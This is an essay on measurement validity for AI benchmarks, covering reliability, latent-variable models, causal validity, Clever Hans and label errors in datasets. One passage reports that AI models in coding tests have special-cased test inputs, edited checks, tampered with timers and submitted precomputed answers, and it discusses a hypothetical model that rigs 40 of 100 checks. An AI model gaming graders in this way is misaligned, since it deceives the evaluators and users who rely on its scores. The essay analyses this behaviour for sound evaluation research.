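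The theory is good at answering the narrower question of how much a score would change if someone repeated the test. An employer about to reject an applicant over two points has good reason to ask it. The confusion comes mostly from the word "true". Brennan notes that people often discuss the true score "as if it were Truth", which Lord and Novick never claimed.

### A questionnaire about gavagai

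In 2017 the psychometrician Andrew Maul tested whether the usual statistical checks would expose a questionnaire that measured nothing. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, describe his three studies. For the first, Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine had made up for an imaginary language. The 400 participants rated their agreement with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". In the second study, the statements were passages of the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler text. The third had no statements, only item numbers with an agreement scale.

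Maul calculated Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability that requires only one sitting. If a questionnaire has k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, then:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.56, for example, give an alpha of 0.91. Researchers usually consider an alpha above about 0.8 good. Maul also used factor analysis to see whether one or two underlying factors could explain the correlations among the answers.

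| Items | Alpha | Shared variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about "gavagai" | 0.91 | 99% by two factors |
| Filler text | 0.96 | 92% by one factor |
| Numbers only | 0.96 | 98% by one factor |

Scores on the gavagai questionnaire also correlated at 0.41 with the original questionnaire about intelligence, and at 0.09 with each of two personality traits. Psychologists often take such correlations as evidence of validity. Maul concluded that researchers should expect figures like these from almost any survey, and should not treat them as evidence that it measures a psychological attribute.

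Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, thought this went too far. Researchers often have to drop or rewrite many items before a real questionnaire gives such tidy results. Maul's items were nearly identical, and people tend to answer the same question in the same way. Each participant might have given "gavagai" a private meaning, such as cheerfulness, and then answered consistently. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been more surprised if items chosen at random from different questionnaires had given equally tidy results. They also pointed out that the standard checks were not designed to show whether a questionnaire measures anything, because they rest on the assumption that its makers chose suitable items.

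Arias et al. repeated the first study with 610 people and asked whether they had given the word a meaning. 81.3 percent said they had, and their answers had a very different structure from the rest. This supports Rhemtulla and colleagues' explanation of the first study, but private meanings are a less likely explanation when every word is nonsense. So Arias et al. gave another 548 people seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit". A single factor fitted the answers almost perfectly, but closer analysis suggested three separate groups of people. One group kept to the middle of the scale, another tended to disagree with everything, and the third answered more or less at random. The single factor therefore did not correspond to any trait that people had more or less of.

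Reliability is still useful despite Maul's results. A questionnaire whose items correlate weakly is unlikely to measure one thing, and alpha can reveal that. But alpha can't distinguish agreement due to the intended attribute from agreement due to a habit of ticking the middle box. Similarly, a benchmark of a hundred near-copies of one multiplication problem would look highly reliable even if it didn't measure the intended attribute.

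### What latent-variable models add

The main alternative to classical test theory keeps the attribute separate from the score. A latent variable is a property that nobody observes directly and that is supposed to explain the answers people give. Researchers have to state how the answers depend on it, and the data can show that they were mistaken. In one widely used model, which Brennan describes, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ gets a question right is:

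P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is roughly the chance of guessing correctly. If c is 0.25, as it might be for a question with four options, a very weak model gets the question right about 25 percent of the time, a very strong one almost always, and one whose ability equals the difficulty 62.5 percent of the time. Some psychometricians prefer versions without c, in which the weakest test-takers almost never succeed. Brennan suggests that those who include c and those who leave it out disagree about what a true score is, with one side interested in whether someone gets the answer right and the other in whether they know it.

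Such a statistical model can expose some faults that reliability hides. If the key wrongly gives 112 for 17 times 6, models that are good at arithmetic will almost never match it, while a weak model occasionally will by accident. Success on this question falls as ability rises, so the question stands out from the others. This works only if most of the scores reflect arithmetic. If most of the models had memorised the key, memorisation would be the latent variable that best explained the scores, and model A would look like the anomaly.

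Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that latent-variable models make sense only if the latent variable is real, and that it can be a cause of the answers. This leads to a causal definition of validity. A strict operationalist can still use the equations to summarise scores, but she can't say that the latent variable explains them. These models also have error terms, and *A causal theory of error scores* (2024) points out that researchers usually leave open what those terms represent. The effect of a wrong answer key or an odd scoring rule can therefore end up in the error term without anyone having considered it.

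*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies this approach to AI. Social scientists had already used latent-variable models to extract a few capabilities from many benchmark scores. But larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the capabilities they found were often little more than a model's size. Computer scientists had started from size instead, using scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as models grow. They made no allowance for measurement error, so their estimates fitted the benchmarks they had too closely and carried over less well to new ones. The thesis combines the two approaches:

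- capability = effect of size + other differences between models
- score = weighted sum of capabilities + measurement error

This combined model fit a large set of public leaderboard results better than the ordinary latent-variable model did, even after a penalty for complexity, and it removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the scaling-law model did. This is good evidence that separating size from capability helps with prediction, but weaker evidence about what the capabilities are, because it consists entirely of benchmark scores.

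The thesis is also too optimistic about combining benchmarks. It suggests that even if each mathematics benchmark has faults, combining many of them should improve the estimate "simply by the law of large numbers". That law averages out only independent errors. If ten benchmarks all use questions from the public web, and a model has memorised many of those questions, all ten scores and their average will be too high.

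### Error bars on AI evaluations

Evaluators often report a score with an error bar, a range that is supposed to show how far off the score might be. One way to calculate the range is to run the model several times and see how much the score varies. Model A scores 95 on every run, so this method gives an error bar of zero width.

Another way is to treat the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. A program draws 100 questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, scores the model on them, and does this thousands of times. For model A, about 95 percent of the scores lie between 91 and 99. That range doesn't include 100, the percentage of problems A actually solves. Model B matches the key on every question, so it scores 100 on every draw. B beats A in about 994 of every 1,000 draws, and an engineer would report that B is better by a statistically significant margin.

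Resampling fails here because each question brings its stored answer with it, right or wrong. About five of the 100 questions in a typical draw have a faulty answer, just as in the original benchmark. Adding more questions from the same source makes matters worse. If 5 percent of the key is always wrong, the range closes in on the wrong number:

| Questions | Model A's score (%) | Range covering about 95 percent of draws |
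|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 91 to 99 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 93.6 to 96.4 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 94.6 to 95.4 |

Brennan's general rule is that evaluators will understate the error if they want a conclusion that holds for any reasonable version of some condition but have data from only one version. He compares this to measuring everything with the same ruler, which makes the results vary less, though strictly they are results about lengths as measured with that ruler. Rerunning a benchmark to get an error bar holds the questions, the answer key and the scoring program fixed, and resampling the questions still leaves the key and the program fixed.

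Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, examines measurement error by varying several conditions at once. In an essay exam where each student writes on several topics and several raters mark every essay, test theorists can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the students, the topics, the raters, and the combinations of these. AI evaluators could likewise score each model with a second, independent answer key. If the second key is correct, model A scores 95 with one key and 100 with the other, which shows that the choice of key affects the score.

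But the theory treats this gap as variation to average out. Models A and B both average 97.5 over the two keys, so they look equally good at arithmetic. Brennan writes that in this theory "error does not mean mistake". Someone has to multiply 17 by 6 to find out which key is wrong.

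## Causal validity and correct answers reached the wrong way

In classical test theory every test measures its own true score perfectly, which leaves no room for the complaint that a test measures the wrong thing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a definition that makes room for it. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if:

1. the attribute exists, and
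2. variations in the attribute cause variations in the results.

A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because higher temperatures make the mercury expand more. If there is no such attribute as gavagai, a questionnaire about it cannot be valid, however reliable it is.

Borsboom and his co-authors rejected judging a test by what it correlates with, arguing that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, brighter lightning tends to come with louder thunder, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. But a microphone recording the thunder doesn't measure light, because blocking the light wouldn't change the recording.

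A strict operationalist cannot use the causal definition of validity. If arithmetic ability is the benchmark score, then differences in ability can't cause differences in scores, because nothing causes itself. If the ability is separate from the score, other things can also affect the score and make it wrong.

A test can be valid in this sense and still give inaccurate results. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high is valid for mass because heavier bags still produce higher readings. The arithmetic benchmark is also valid, provided that models better at arithmetic generally match more of the 95 correct entries in its key. But model A's score is 5 points too low because of the faulty entries, and model B's 100 came from memory. Under this definition, a test either measures something or doesn't, and how well it measures it is a separate question.

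### Networks of laws and interpretations of scores

Two older accounts of validity do not involve causation. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a theoretical term gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it to other terms and to observations. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) uses reasoning as an example. Psychologists expect people who reason well to have good working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and they expect reasoning to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. On this account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores show that pattern.

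Borsboom and his co-authors objected that psychological theories are too loose for the network to single out one attribute, since many things besides reasoning go with a good working memory. Freiesleben attributes this problem to networks with too few connections rather than to the idea itself. Researchers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same AI model, whereas it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests.

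Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, held that validity belongs to interpretations of scores rather than to tests. Model A's score of 95 is good evidence that it matches 95 percent of the answer key, but poor evidence that it gets 5 percent of its sums wrong. According to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Messick turned what psychologists had treated as separate types of validity into kinds of evidence about what scores mean. He also included the ethical consequences of using a test as part of validity, and critics complained that the concept had come to cover almost everything.

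| Account | What makes an arithmetic test valid | What is wrong with model B's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Its scores relate to other scores as theory predicts | It does not fit B's results on related tests |
| Messick and Kane | Evidence supports reading the scores as arithmetic | The evidence does not support that reading |
| Borsboom and co-authors | Differences in arithmetic cause differences in scores | Something other than arithmetic produced it |

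These accounts conflict less than their defenders sometimes suggest. *Primacy of theory?* (Ramminger and Jacobs) notes that Cronbach and Meehl, like Borsboom and his co-authors, treated validity as a criterion for successful measurement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) regards the causal account as a theory of what validity is and Kane's as a theory of how people can establish it. That seems right, because an evaluator who uses Kane's approach to argue that a score reflects arithmetic ability needs some idea of what would make her conclusion true, and a causal link between the ability and the score is a good candidate.

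### The climber, the horse and the grading program

Taller people weigh more partly because they are taller, so differences in height cause differences in what a bathroom scale shows. Taken literally, the 2004 definition therefore makes the scale a valid test of height. Hardly anyone would accept that, because height affects the reading in the wrong way, through its effect on weight.

The philosopher Donald Davidson met the same difficulty in the theory of action. He thought someone acts intentionally when her beliefs and desires cause what she does. In 1973 he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the man falls. His belief and desire caused his grip to loosen, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers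 call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out the right kind of chain.

Test results can go wrong in this way, or more simply, because the attribute plays no part in them. In 1904 people in Berlin came to watch a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to calculate. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, Hans went from being right about nine times in ten to less than one time in ten. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and straightened slightly when the taps reached the right number.

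Hans's answers depended on the questioner's arithmetic rather than his own. A questioner who mistakenly believed that 17 times 6 was 112 would presumably have got 112 taps.

Developers and evaluators of AI systems have documented similar results in coding tests in recent years. In a typical test, a model writes or repairs a program, and a grading program runs small checks on the result. Some models have written code that recognises the inputs used in the checks and returns the expected outputs, but handles no other inputs. Others have edited the checks. On tasks that reward fast programs, models have tampered with the timer, or found and submitted the answer that the grading program had already computed.

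Cases of tampering with a grading program are harder than Clever Hans because tampering takes skill. Suppose models G and H take a test of 100 repair tasks. G repairs 60 programs and rigs the checks on the other 40, so it scores 100. H repairs 50 and scores 50, because it isn't a good enough coder to work out how the checks operate. The difference in coding ability produced the whole 50-point gap, although G repaired only 10 more programs than H. The test is therefore valid for coding ability under the 2004 definition, even though that ability seems to have caused G's last 40 passes in the wrong way, as with the climber's loosened grip.

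Evaluators can remove part of the problem by naming a narrower attribute. If the test is meant to measure the ability to repair programs, then skill at rigging checks is a separate influence on the score, like the faulty entries in the arithmetic key, and G's score is 40 points too high. But this doesn't cover every case. G might find a bug and start to repair it, but its half-finished repair might make the program crash in a way that the grading program records as a pass. A model that couldn't find the bug would have left the program running and failed the test. In this case, the ability that the evaluators wanted to measure caused the pass, even though the program still doesn't work.

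### What the right route might be

An evaluator might say that a correct answer counts only if the model reached it by the process the test's designers had in mind. Psychologists already look for "response process evidence", which is evidence that test-takers do the kind of thinking that the interpretation of the score assumes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where that thinking is absent. For example, a model may agree that it feels anxious in social situations because those words often occur together in its training data, without any process that resembles anxiety.

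Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, turns this into a procedure for models used as measuring instruments. Social scientists now often have language models label texts, for example by marking which online comments express moral concern about harm. Pita would break that concept into parts. The text has to present the suffering of a being that can suffer, the author has to treat the suffering as morally relevant and take a stance towards it, and the case has to be distinct from a complaint about, say, fairness. The model judges each part separately and quotes the passage that supports its judgment, and a stated rule combines the results. When a label is wrong, researchers can see which part failed. But Pita also points out that writing out reasons doesn't show that a model used them. The same doubt applies to each part, since a model could judge "the text presents suffering"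 by a shortcut and quote a suitable sentence afterwards.

Designers' intentions are also a poor guide by themselves. The designers of the repair test probably imagined a model that reads the program, finds the fault and changes a few lines. Accepting only that method would rule out rigging the checks, but it would also rule out discarding the program and writing a better one, which most people would count as a success.

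Another proposal is that the right way to reach an answer is one that keeps working when irrelevant conditions change. Pfungst tested for this by changing the conditions, and researchers have done the same with language models. Pita describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual examples, a model could do well by answering yes whenever the two sentences shared most of their words. McCoy and colleagues then built cases in which that rule gives the wrong answer. The models got fewer than 10 percent of these right, while guessing would have gotten 50 percent and people got 97 percent.

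In an example Lin gives, GPT models responding to moral dilemmas had seemed to prefer saving more lives, and humans over animals. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed, so the original answers did not come from a stable view about whom to save.

However, someone has to choose which changes to make. Many people who can multiply would struggle with Roman numerals, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't do arithmetic. A wrong method can also be very reliable. G could pass a thousand new repair tasks by rigging the checks, as long as the grading program stayed the same. An evaluator would have to suspect this before she thought to have someone run G's finished programs on a different computer, where 40 in every 100 would fail.

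Looking inside the model might supply it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and they can alter those parts and see how the answers change. Nobody could do this with Hans. Freiesleben thinks the results are too fragmentary to settle questions about reasoning. They mostly concern narrow questions, such as how a model stores facts about Paris, represents the Golden Gate Bridge or adds two numbers.

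The work on addition also shows that finding the method a model uses doesn't settle whether it is the right one. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that language models use a form of trigonometry to add. No designer of an arithmetic test had that method in mind. But if it gives correct sums for numbers that were not in the model's training data, it would be odd to deny that the model can add. Evidence from inside a model is most useful for predicting the conditions under which its method will fail. The standard for a good method still has to come from the situations in which people want to rely on the ability.

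### Objections to the causal definition

Freiesleben's main objection is that the attribute may not exist. Biological and cognitive mechanisms plausibly underlie human reasoning, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. He considers three replies. Defenders of the causal account could wait for interpretability research to find the attribute. They could accept that nobody can measure an attribute that doesn't exist and stop attributing capabilities to models, but he thinks this is too restrictive because talking about capabilities helps people predict what models do. Or they could identify the capability with the behaviour, but then the capability no longer causes the behaviour, because good behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't produce good behaviour on another.

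The objection is much stronger for "reasoning" than for "two-digit multiplication". A model that correctly multiplies thousands of pairs of numbers it has never seen must contain something that computes the products, even if nobody has located it. But "reasoning" covers a dozen loosely related skills, so correct answers on a reasoning test need not come from any single thing in the model. Under the causal definition, the score is then an index and not a measurement, which is a reasonable description of many benchmarks.

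In their earlier paper on latent variables, Borsboom and colleagues had argued that a cause of differences between people need not operate within any one of them. Differences in intelligence might cause differences in test scores even if nothing called "intelligence" causes John's score. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. For example, smoking couldn't cause cancer in a population if it made no difference to any individual smoker.

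Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answered that smoking is a fact about one person, whereas a position on the general factor of intelligence is a comparison. If John's position is 1, that means only that 84 percent of people are below him. Someone could lower it to 0 by changing John or by raising everyone else. Similarly, an AI model drops from first to second on a leaderboard when a better one comes out, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Borsboom defended this purely comparative reading but conceded that it is unsatisfying and makes little sense of searches for "genes for intelligence" or studies of how antidepressants affect depression.

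The capabilities that researchers extract from leaderboards describe differences between models. A factor that separates 96 models may not correspond to a mechanism within any one of them. Psychologists can rarely test this cleanly in a person, but AI developers can train a copy of one model to multiply, using problems unlike those on the benchmark, and see whether the copy's benchmark score rises. If it does, and the copy also multiplies better outside the benchmark, then the ability affects the score within that model.

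Critics can also point out that one ability can take many forms. One model might find 17 times 6 by adding 10 times 6 to 7 times 6, another by subtracting 3 times 6 from 20 times 6, and a third by running a calculator program, so no single process connects arithmetic ability with the answer 102. The 2004 definition requires only that better arithmetic lead to better scores, through any number of processes. A firm that wants its invoices totalled could accept the calculator, but a researcher studying how networks represent numbers would have to exclude it. Both can be right because they want to measure different abilities, but each needs to specify which ability before looking at the scores.

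### Validity theory for language models

Recent papers on AI evaluation have taken up all three accounts. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane. They treat a benchmark score as a measurement from which people draw conclusions with the help of further assumptions:

measurement and assumptions → conclusion

Researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The most basic conclusion is that a model would do about as well on new examples of the same kind as it did on the test. This follows if the model wasn't trained on the test data, the examples are independent random draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

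Model A can satisfy all of these conditions and still score 95 because of the faulty key. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for additional conditions for conclusions about other problems or a broader concept. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used to judge progress in image classification as a whole.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* describes a more direct check. The paper compares MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short patient descriptions, with real hospital records, each containing a doctor's note and the decision that followed, to see whether models that do well on the questions can also apply medical knowledge in practice.

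Freiesleben, writing alone, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach. He would have researchers draw up the nomological network before writing any questions. For reasoning, he starts from a theory of human abilities in which broader capabilities are made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the combined score correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence. If it doesn't, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

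This approach lets researchers start now, without knowing how a model works inside. But it would not catch model G. If all the coding benchmarks used similar grading programs, rigging the checks would raise G's scores on all of them, and the correlations would match the theory's predictions. Freiesleben accepts that such agreement falls short of Borsboom's causal standard. He argues that it is at least necessary for meeting that standard, since real causes would produce correlations, and that even without such causes it gives some justification for using psychological terms.

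*AI Psychometrics* (2026) also looks for patterns in the answers. It counts a psychological model derived from language models' responses as externally valid when that model matches the one derived from people's responses. A language model could pass this check by reproducing patterns in human text, even if it lacked the attribute being measured.

Lin adopts the causal condition for this reason, and asks for more evidence for stronger claims. Someone who uses a language model to sort texts may need to show only that it is accurate and consistent. Someone who says that a model is anxious has to show that "anxiety" refers to something in the model. Anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have either. Instead of assuming that the human concept applies, Lin suggests defining counterparts of psychological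 concepts that would play the same theoretical role in a machine. Human questionnaires are also unreliable when given to language models, since some models endorse both the statement that they are extroverts and the statement that they are introverts.

Accuracy can be a misleading standard even for sorting texts. Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen labels devised by sociologists. For ten of the labels, the best model's errors depended on who was speaking. Its errors about low ambition for children's education differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that they could reverse the apparent relationship and produce a finding absent from the interviews. A conventional program trained on the sociologists' own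 labels made errors of this kind on only one label, so the difficulty of the task does not explain them. Ashwin and colleagues could show the pattern in the errors but not its cause.

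## Mistaken labels and disagreement between annotators

Ashwin and colleagues had to treat sociologists' labels as correct in order to count a language model's errors in labelling interviews. Most benchmarks depend on human labels in the same way, and the gold label for an item is often the one most annotators chose. Taken strictly, this rule is an operational definition of the right answer, so the majority cannot be wrong, and an annotator who disagrees is mistaken even if she was the only one who looked carefully.

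### Where gold labels come from

*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes four common sources of gold labels: instruments, experts, crowds and synthetic data. Each involves choices that someone could have made differently. In a catalogue of craters on Mars, for example, researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had an image of the spot without the crater and a later image with it. A recent crater would therefore count as "not fresh" if no spacecraft had photographed the ground before it formed.

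A well-known dataset uses a field guide to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. It puts mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and doesn't record which ones they were. This rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms, but a program that correctly labels one of these mushrooms edible is marked wrong. Expert judgments also vary. Two radiologists may read the same scan differently, and one radiologist may read it differently on another day.

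ImageNet's makers paid about 49,000 workers from 167 countries to say whether a given object appeared in a photograph, and kept the photograph if enough workers agreed. With synthetic data, researchers can know the correct label because they created the data. For example, some have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and programs find them. The researchers know where each nodule is, but it may not look much like a real one.

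### Facts, conventions and judgements

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that a single gold label makes sense when annotators largely agree, as they would on whether an image contains a bird or whether "learn" is a verb. She thinks a single label often makes no sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. These examples also differ in what could make the majority wrong.

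Five annotators can all agree on a label and still be wrong, because their votes don't change the facts, such as whether a bird was in front of the camera or whether 17 times 6 is 102.

"Learn" is a verb because of two conventions: how English speakers use it and how grammarians classify words. If enough speakers changed their usage, the right label would change too. But five annotators are too few to change a convention, and they can misapply one that they would accept on reflection. Sometimes the convention is only a rule in the annotators' instructions. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." One project's guidelines told annotators to assume that people's locations don't change, so the correct label placed her in the capital, even though she seems to have left it. An annotator who followed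 the guidelines made no mistake, but the rule was poor.

It is hardest to say what a majority of annotators could be wrong about when the label is a matter of judgement, as toxicity is. Aroyo and Welty point out that annotators looking for mentions of terrorists would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. They consider both labels valid for their time. Others might say that the earlier annotators lacked information or judged badly.

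Annotators may also answer different questions without noticing. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts wrongly marked it as saying that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true. Lay workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

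### The 2021 audit of ten datasets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a program to pick out suspicious ones. For each dataset, they obtained a model's predictions for items it had not trained on. The program compared these predictions with the stored labels to estimate how often people mistook each class for each other class. A tiger, for instance, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". The program then flagged the items for which the model most confidently predicted a different label from the stored one.

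Five paid workers reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets, and chose the stored label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the stored label as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it alone. On average, about half of the flagged items were errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for a collection of quick sketches.

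The study found 2,916 label errors in the 50,000 ImageNet images, but the workers agreed on the model's suggestion as a replacement in only 1,428 cases. In another 597, a majority saw both the original label's object and the suggested one in the picture. The fault there lay in allowing only one label for a picture of two things, so the original labels were not exactly false.

Experts then reviewed a sample of ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. They found errors in the images the program had flagged about as often as the workers had, but more often decided that neither suggested label fitted. They also found errors in 16 percent of the unflagged images, which would put ImageNet's true error rate closer to 20 percent than to 6.

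Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images whose labels were corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggested that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic mistakes in the labels. They warned that in a dataset with more errors, someone relying on the original labels could choose the worse model. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3 percent to 9 percent.

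Part of that reversal probably comes from how they selected the images. Each image had an original label and a different corrected label, and a model's answer could match only one of them, so a model that scored high on the original labels had to score low on the corrected ones. ResNet-50 had also suggested the corrected labels, which may have favoured it and the closely related ResNet-18.

Northcutt and colleagues noted that even when all five workers in the audit agreed on a correction, it was not always right. They could say this only because they took the label to describe the photograph and used the vote as evidence of what was in it. A strict operationalist would say that the audit, which replaced one vote with another, changed the definition of the label rather than correcting errors.

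### Estimating the truth from the votes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to treat votes as evidence. They were concerned with patients' records, where several people may record different answers and nobody has the true one. Their model supposes that each item has an unseen true class and that each annotator has certain error rates, such as how often she calls a healthy patient ill. For any class k,

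P(k, given the labels) ∝ P(k) × P(first label, if k is true) × P(second label, if k is true) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose five annotators check the stored answers in the arithmetic benchmark, marking each as right or wrong. For 17 times 6, three mark 112 as right and two mark it as wrong. Suppose also that half of the stored answers under review are right, and that every annotator judges right and wrong answers correctly 80 percent of the time. The probability of this pattern of votes is then:

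- 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048 if 112 is right
- 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.00512 if 112 is wrong

The first figure is four times the second, so under the model, 112 has an 80 percent chance of being right. This result depends heavily on the annotators' accuracy.

| Accuracy of the three who accept 112 | Accuracy of the two who reject it | Probability that 112 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 90% | 4% |
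| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

So the majority can be overruled, which would be impossible if its choice defined the right answer. But this requires knowing how accurate each annotator is. Dawid and Skene had no answer key, so they estimated the annotators' accuracy and the correct labels together. Their method can start by treating the majority's choice on each item as true and counting how often each annotator agrees with it. Those rates give new probabilities for each item's label, which give new rates, and so on until the figures settle. A careless annotator who disagrees with everyone across hundreds of items gradually loses influence.

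The procedure can go wrong when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the five check 100 stored answers. Three of them look everything up in the same faulty textbook and mislabel the same ten answers, while the other two work out every sum correctly. The majority always follows the textbook, so the first round of counting estimates the accuracy of the three at 100 percent and that of the other two at 90 percent. Even if the procedure caps the estimate for the three at 99 percent, the model still produces the result in the last row of the table, a probability close to 1 that 112 is right.

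*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes a model which assumes that, given the true class, annotators err independently of one another. The paper says this simplifies reality but has proved very useful, which is fair when mistakes come mainly from carelessness. The assumption fails when annotators learn the same mistake from the same textbook, and adding more annotators who use that book would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong label.

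Researchers can't determine from the votes alone whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong. In a yes-or-no task, the model fits the votes exactly as well if every item's true class is reversed and each annotator's accuracy is changed from 80 percent to 20. Researchers therefore have to make a second assumption, that annotators are mostly right, or supply some answers themselves. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did both when combining two language models' labels for code comments, starting the calculation from 400 labels by people and from settings that favoured accurate annotators.

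*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid and Skene model for combining several language models that have different biases. If the language models learned from much the same text, though, they may share mistakes as the three textbook owners did. The same work describes an extension, GLAD, that also allows for hard items:

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

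Here α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is zero, even the best annotator is right only half the time. GLAD can therefore attribute a three-to-two split to the item's difficulty. Neither model can represent an item with two good answers, because both assume that every item has exactly one true class. Given three votes for "toxic" and two against, both models output a probability that the comment is toxic, even if there is no fact about whether it is.

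### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty reject that assumption. They hold that outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement, and that disagreement between annotators is informative. In their medical task, every worker agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". Workers disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus. Their disagreement showed that the second sentence was vague, which a majority vote would have hidden.

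They therefore recorded how many workers chose each relation for each sentence. In their experiments, the proportions stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. The medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 percent of the sentences, and on those the workers' most common choice nearly always matched the experts' choice.

They are less relativist in practice than in theory. They said that experts made mistakes by seeing relations that a sentence didn't express, which implies that the sentence had a correct reading. They also classed as low quality any worker who consistently disagreed with the crowd and had no like-minded colleagues. That rule catches people who click at random, but it would also catch the only worker who read every sentence properly. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, which compares labels made in this way with majority votes on four tasks,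 concludes that measuring disagreement is essential to good data. But calling one set of labels better than another requires a standard separate from both, as Russell said of procedures.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement between annotators is only noise. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to assume that the first sentence was true and rate, on a sliding scale from −50 to 50, how likely the second was. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

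They reasoned that if disagreement were noise around one true answer, the ratings for each pair should form a single bell curve. They set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest, and checked which fit better predicted the set-aside ratings. For most pairs, the single curve did as well as the mixture. But in 20 percent of pairs, the ratings fell into two groups, with more than a fifth of the weight in the smaller one, and the mixture generally predicted the set-aside ratings better. For example, people were split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

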